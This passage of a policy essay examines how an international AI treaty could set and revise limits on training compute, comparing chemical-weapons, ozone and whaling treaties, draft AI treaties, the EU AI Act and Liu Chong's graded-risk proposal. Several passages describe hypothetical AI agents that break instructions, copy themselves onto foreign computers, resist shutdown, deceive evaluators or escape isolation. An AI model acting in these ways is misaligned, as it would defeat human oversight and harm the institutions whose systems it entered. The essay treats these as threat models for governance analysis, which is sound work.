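Congress never held a full vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, Syria joined the treaty that bans them, and by June 2014 ships had carried away the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. That was probably more than air strikes would have achieved, but the disarmament was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airbase.

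Obama's opponents cited the episode for years as proof of weakness. Two weeks after the Ghouta attack, he had said that the world had set the red line, not him, because most governments had already outlawed chemical weapons. The remark sounded evasive, but a leader defending a line that many countries share, like the one against nuclear weapons, can point to more than his own promise.

### What a government could show

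An accusation about AI would need to establish what happened and who did it, to people who remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons. American officials would start at a disadvantage at home, because 67% of adults in an AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

A data centre is the easiest thing to photograph. When Adlai Stevenson showed the UN Security Council aerial pictures of Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962, viewers could compare them with earlier pictures of the same fields. But the presence of the missiles was itself the offence, whereas a picture of a data centre shows only that somebody could be training a large model there. The owner can reply that it is using the chips to answer customers' questions. Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the Security Council also relied on satellite pictures of buildings and vehicles, and its guesses about their purpose turned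 out to be wrong.

The wording of the treaty can solve much of this problem. If it requires each country to declare its large clusters, an undeclared one is a breach whatever its chips are doing, and a photograph with a map reference proves most of the case. The treaty could also make expelling inspectors a breach. When North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, people could understand why that mattered without technical knowledge. Small hidden sites remain a problem, because a photograph of a shipping container would not persuade anyone that a country had broken the treaty.

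An amount of training compute is harder to show the public than a data center. A leader would have to explain what FLOP are and how analysts estimated the number. If he had publicly promised to punish any excess, an error as large as those in American estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields could leave him committed to punishing a country that had kept to the cap.

**A test score** has the same problem and depends on trust in the testers. "Their model scored 0.68 and the limit is 0.70" means nothing to most voters, and the rival can blame the choice of text. If the model has been released for download, though, universities in countries that support neither side could repeat the test. A limit on what a model can do would be easier to defend, because journalists could watch a released model do the forbidden task, and a demonstration is more persuasive than a number.

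A self-copying system would leave victims who could report what happened. If copies were running on hospital or bank computers in several countries, independent security firms could examine them, and no government would have to reveal a spy satellite or an intercepted call to show that the system had spread. Identifying who was responsible would take longer. The WannaCry worm disabled computers around the world in May 2017, including many in British hospitals, but the American government didn't publicly blame North Korea until December.

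A copy of an AI model might carry better evidence of its origin than an ordinary worm does, because investigators could compare its parameters with those of known models. If they matched a released Chinese model, investigators would know which model it was, but anyone in the world could have started it. If the model were unreleased, only its developer would have the original to compare. In either case, a government could repeat Putin's defence of Syria by accepting that an attack had happened but disputing who did it.

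A ban on superintelligence has the most support, but a violation would be the hardest to prove. Under the definition Bryson Gillette gave voters, an accuser would have to show that a rival's system was smarter than humans at nearly everything, without ever having used it and while it was probably in a guarded building. A leader who wanted to avoid a confrontation could point to ordinary tasks at which the system still failed and tell voters that it wasn't superintelligence yet.

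## A broad aim with adjustable technical limits

The main text of a treaty could state the aim in words that voters understand, and an annex could set a numerical limit that inspectors can check and officials can change without renegotiating the treaty. Treaties on chemical weapons and on the ozone layer already combine a lasting aim with limits that members can revise.

### Poisons defined by purpose

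The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A tonne of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon if put in bombs. Lawyers call this definition the general purpose criterion.

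An annex lists specific chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. The schedules mainly determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. Chlorine is on none of them, but the convention's broad definition still covers it when it is used as a weapon. In 2021, investigators from the organisation that runs the convention found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

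Changing the convention's main text requires a conference at which no member votes against the change, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Changing a schedule is easier:

1. A member sends a proposal to the organisation's director-general, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it is approved.
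4. If anyone objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.
5. The change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces its approval.

The members first used this procedure to change the schedules after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union that no schedule listed. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, denied responsibility and offered its own list. The council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected, so the proposal went to the full conference. That November the conference adopted it and a revised version of Russia's by consensus, and the new entries took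 effect in June 2020.

Adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took 20 months after the 2018 Salisbury attack, but nobody could argue in the meantime that they were legal weapons, because the treaty's general purpose criterion already covered them. An AI treaty with a broad aim would have similar protection while the parties argued about a numerical limit.

The criterion itself would work badly for AI, though, because it classifies a chemical as a weapon by what its owner intends to do with it. A company that trains a dangerously capable model probably intends to sell it for ordinary work such as accounting. An AI treaty would have to forbid an outcome whatever the developer intended, and inspectors would find that outcome harder to recognise than nerve gas in a shell.

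### Cutting CFCs faster than planned

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to protect the ozone layer but did not commit to any particular cut. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to set percentages of each country's 1986 level.

The protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the amount or the timetable for a substance that the protocol already controls. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and a government that wants an adjustment must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting of the parties. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every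 party, including any that voted against it, six months after the United Nations formally notifies them. An amendment, which is needed to control a new substance, binds only the countries that ratify it.

The table shows how two adjustments changed the CFC limits for developed countries.

| Agreed in | Allowed in 1994 | Allowed in 1996 | Allowed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
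| London, 1990 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The Copenhagen adjustment took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting. An amendment from the same meeting added substances such as the pesticide methyl bromide. It took effect nine months after the adjustment did, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

Two things made these revisions easier than revisions of an AI cap would be. Chemical companies were finding substitutes, so each cut was less painful than it would have been a few years earlier, while cuts to an AI cap would probably become more painful as AI became more valuable. And once the parties had agreed on zero as the goal in 1990, they argued mainly about when to reach it. A falling cap on training compute has no such endpoint unless the parties intend to end AI training altogether.

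### Who could change the number

Both draft AI treaties and the European Union's AI Act pair a general aim with a number that somebody can change.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning human-level AI and superintelligence by name, and separately banning systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the compute limit. An international agency would be responsible for adjusting it, and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. But the parties would commit only to negotiating in good faith about creating this agency. The articles on revision contain no voting rules and don't specify who could change the limit before the agency existed.

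MIRI's draft starts from the same 10^24 and allows changes after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifying the agreement, so that it can respond quickly. That is sensible when methods can improve several-fold in a year, but it gives up an important feature of the Montreal Protocol, which lets two-thirds of nearly 200 countries bind the rest. One reluctant country can't stop a revision under that rule, but either member of a two-country council presumably could.

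The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It tells the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold by designating it a systemic risk, on grounds such as its test results or number of users.

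| Rule | Who decides | Can one country block a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules | Conference of all members, if anyone objects | No, but it can cause delay |
| Montreal adjustments | Meeting of the parties | No |
| Miotti's draft | An agency that doesn't exist yet | Unclear |
| MIRI's draft | A council that starts with the United States and China | Probably, while it has two members |
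| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No |

The European rule would also be a poor model for a cap because the Act targets models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If leading developers keep using more compute, the Commission has a reason to raise the threshold, whereas a cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall. Diplomats could cite the EU's procedure for changing the threshold as a precedent, but they would have to give whoever used it a different instruction.

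### Bargaining again every year

A limit that changes may stop being a focal point, because each revision requires the two governments to find a new number that each expects the other to accept. Their positions may have changed since the last agreement, and either can demand something unrelated in return for its consent. For example, Beijing might agree to lower a cap only if Washington licensed more chip exports. The current limit would also lose authority as a revision approached, because a developer 10% over it could argue that everyone expected it to rise.

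International whaling is the best case for this objection. The 1946 whaling convention has a broad aim, to conserve whale stocks so that the industry can develop in an orderly way, and a schedule of catch limits that members can change by a three-quarters vote. A government that objects within 90 days isn't bound by a change. For years the members set Antarctic quotas higher than whale stocks could sustain, partly because whaling nations could object or leave. The treaty still aimed at conservation, but the quota for the 1962–63 season was so high that the fleets couldn't find enough whales to fill it.

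The parties can converge on a procedure instead of a number. Until 1975, Congress had to vote for each increase in American Social Security pensions. Since then, increases have followed the price index, and Congress can still change the formula but rarely does. People expect the formula to apply because it applied last year, which is why Schelling expected any focal point to hold. People might come to expect a rule such as "the cap falls to a third every year" in the same way.

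Whether the reply works for a compute cap depends largely on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and the parties then deadlock for two years. The cap could stay there until both agree to lower it, or it could fall each year to a third of its previous level until both agree to stop the reductions. The table compares the results under these two rules, using Ho and colleagues' estimated range for how long it takes the compute needed for a given performance to halve.

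| Compute needed halves every | Cut needed over two years | Cap stays put | Cap falls automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3x | 3.3x too loose | 2.7x too tight |
| 8 months | 8x | 8x too loose | 1.1x too tight |
| 5 months | 28x | 28x too loose | 3.1x too loose |

The automatic cap is wrong by at most about 3x here, and the unchanged one by up to 28x. An automatic cap also changes the bargaining, because a government that wants a looser cap has to persuade its rival to loosen it, whereas under an unchanged cap it only has to refuse every proposal. So the objection is right about a cap that needs fresh agreement each year, but much weaker against one that adjusts automatically.

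The automatic rule would still need a rate that stands out. Cutting the cap to a third every year is close to the research estimate, but rivals might ask why it shouldn't be a half. A tenfold cut every two years is almost the same speed (3.2x a year) and easier to remember, and it would move the cap from one power of ten to the next. But it would also encourage developers to rush large runs through just before each cut, as the United States rushed to test its large warheads before the 150-kiloton limit began. Cutting the cap by about 9% a month would give the same result after two years without the rush, but the limit would then usually be a number that is hard to remember.

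Miotti's draft deals differently with the rush to train models before a cut. It forbids states to possess or use systems above the threshold, as well as to develop them, so a model trained the day before a cut could become illegal the day after. That removes the incentive to rush, but each cut could also force the shutdown of products people are using, so governments would resist cuts more strongly. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, which would leave the incentive in place.

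Neither draft solves the problem of secret improvements. A laboratory that finds a way to train equally capable models with a fifth of the compute has a strong incentive to keep it secret, because telling the technical body would lower the cap and might reveal the method to its rivals. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone without asking the chemical companies, but the technical body's experts would have to rely mainly on published methods and the code they saw during inspections, so they would probably underestimate progress.

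### Liu Chong's graded levels

Liu Chong, who directs a research centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), doubts that governments should start with a line. CICIR is linked to China's Ministry of State Security. 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, describes the proposal he made soon after the September summit.

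Liu argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to fix a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He thinks the two countries should build a system that adjusts the strength of the response as the risk changes, instead of defining abstract red lines. They would begin by agreeing on terms that officials, companies and researchers all understand. He proposes common criteria for how much autonomous behaviour counts as dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when rising risk means that developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to copy the other's industrial policy or share its technology, and the arrangement is meant to last even if competition gets worse.

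The ladder below is an invented example of how such a system might look.

| Level | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks its instructions inside its developer's own network | The developer tells its own government |
| 2 | An agent breaks into computers in another country | The two governments notify each other within a day |
| 3 | The developer can't stop the agent within a day | The developer suspends training and admits foreign inspectors |
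| 4 | Copies keep running and nobody can shut them down | Both countries stop all large training runs |

A ladder has an advantage over a single line because it allows small responses to small breaches. In the earlier example of a gradual breach, a country tolerated steps of 8 units because it would have lost 10 by responding. If it would lose only 3 by using an agreed response, responding to the first step would be worthwhile, provided the rival also lost more from the response than it gained from the step. The country wouldn't have to threaten to abandon the whole agreement over a minor excess, a threat that the rival might not believe.

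But a ladder has intermediate levels where a government can stop, which a bright line lacks. A government could decide that a new model was worth the level 2 penalties and deliberately accept them. That is tolerable if the harm at level 2 is limited and reversible. It would be a poor way to handle superintelligence, because there might no longer be anyone able to apply level 4. A ladder triggered by incidents also responds only after something has gone wrong, and there would be three boundaries to argue about instead of one.

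Liu's third question is when developers must stop training, and any system that limits training, even a flexible one, must also draw a line to answer it. His proposal is therefore less opposed to a cap than his criticism of red lines suggests, though he would set the cap later, after the two sides had agreed on how to describe risks. He gives no levels or numbers in the Korean account, and a government that wanted to avoid any binding limit could discuss terminology for years.

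China already revises its rules on AI risk this way. Its AI safety framework first mentioned a loss of control in September 2024, including AI that might obtain resources and copy itself, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence, and the authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). According to Zheng Youde, a commentator for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, in 郑 (2026), *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, the new version grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. It also lists behaviour such as deceiving evaluators and escaping from isolation. American companies grade risks too, and OpenAI's "evolving limits" follow the same idea. The two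 countries might therefore find it easier to agree on graded levels than on a single number, since officials and companies on both sides already use them.

Liu's scheme isn't neutral, though. He thinks American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of the strongest American models are closed to outsiders. Washington would probably see this as a request for information about the models it most wants to protect.

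### Those who want one line

Other Chinese specialists still talk about fixed lines. Li Yan, who heads a technology and cybersecurity institute at Liu's organisation, argues in 李, *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that healthy competition needs multilateral rules, which could "cap" its intensity or draw "red lines". A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and concludes that "identifying mutually acceptable red lines is crucial". Its reasoning is the opposite of Liu's, because it treats red lines as the practical alternative to a total ban. Yi Zeng signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and in *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview about the call for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence, he explained why safety should come first.

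It is hard to tell which of these views has influence in Beijing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned days before the Shenzhen summit that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the article didn't call for AI to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

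American supporters of a fixed line tend to stress urgency. Representative Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI as well as ban superintelligence, and says it "can't wait until 2027". Liu's plan begins with a shared vocabulary, so it could hardly meet that deadline. Segerie's created threshold, which experts would update, resembles the treaty-and-annex design.

The strongest argument for fixing some rules in advance is that pressure can distort later decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, military commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. Officials managing a graded system would face a similar temptation. If reclassifying an incident from level 3 to level 2 would let a valuable training run continue, somebody would find reasons to do it. Drafters could reduce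 this temptation by fixing the trigger for a complete halt in the treaty and letting the technical body adjust only the levels below it.
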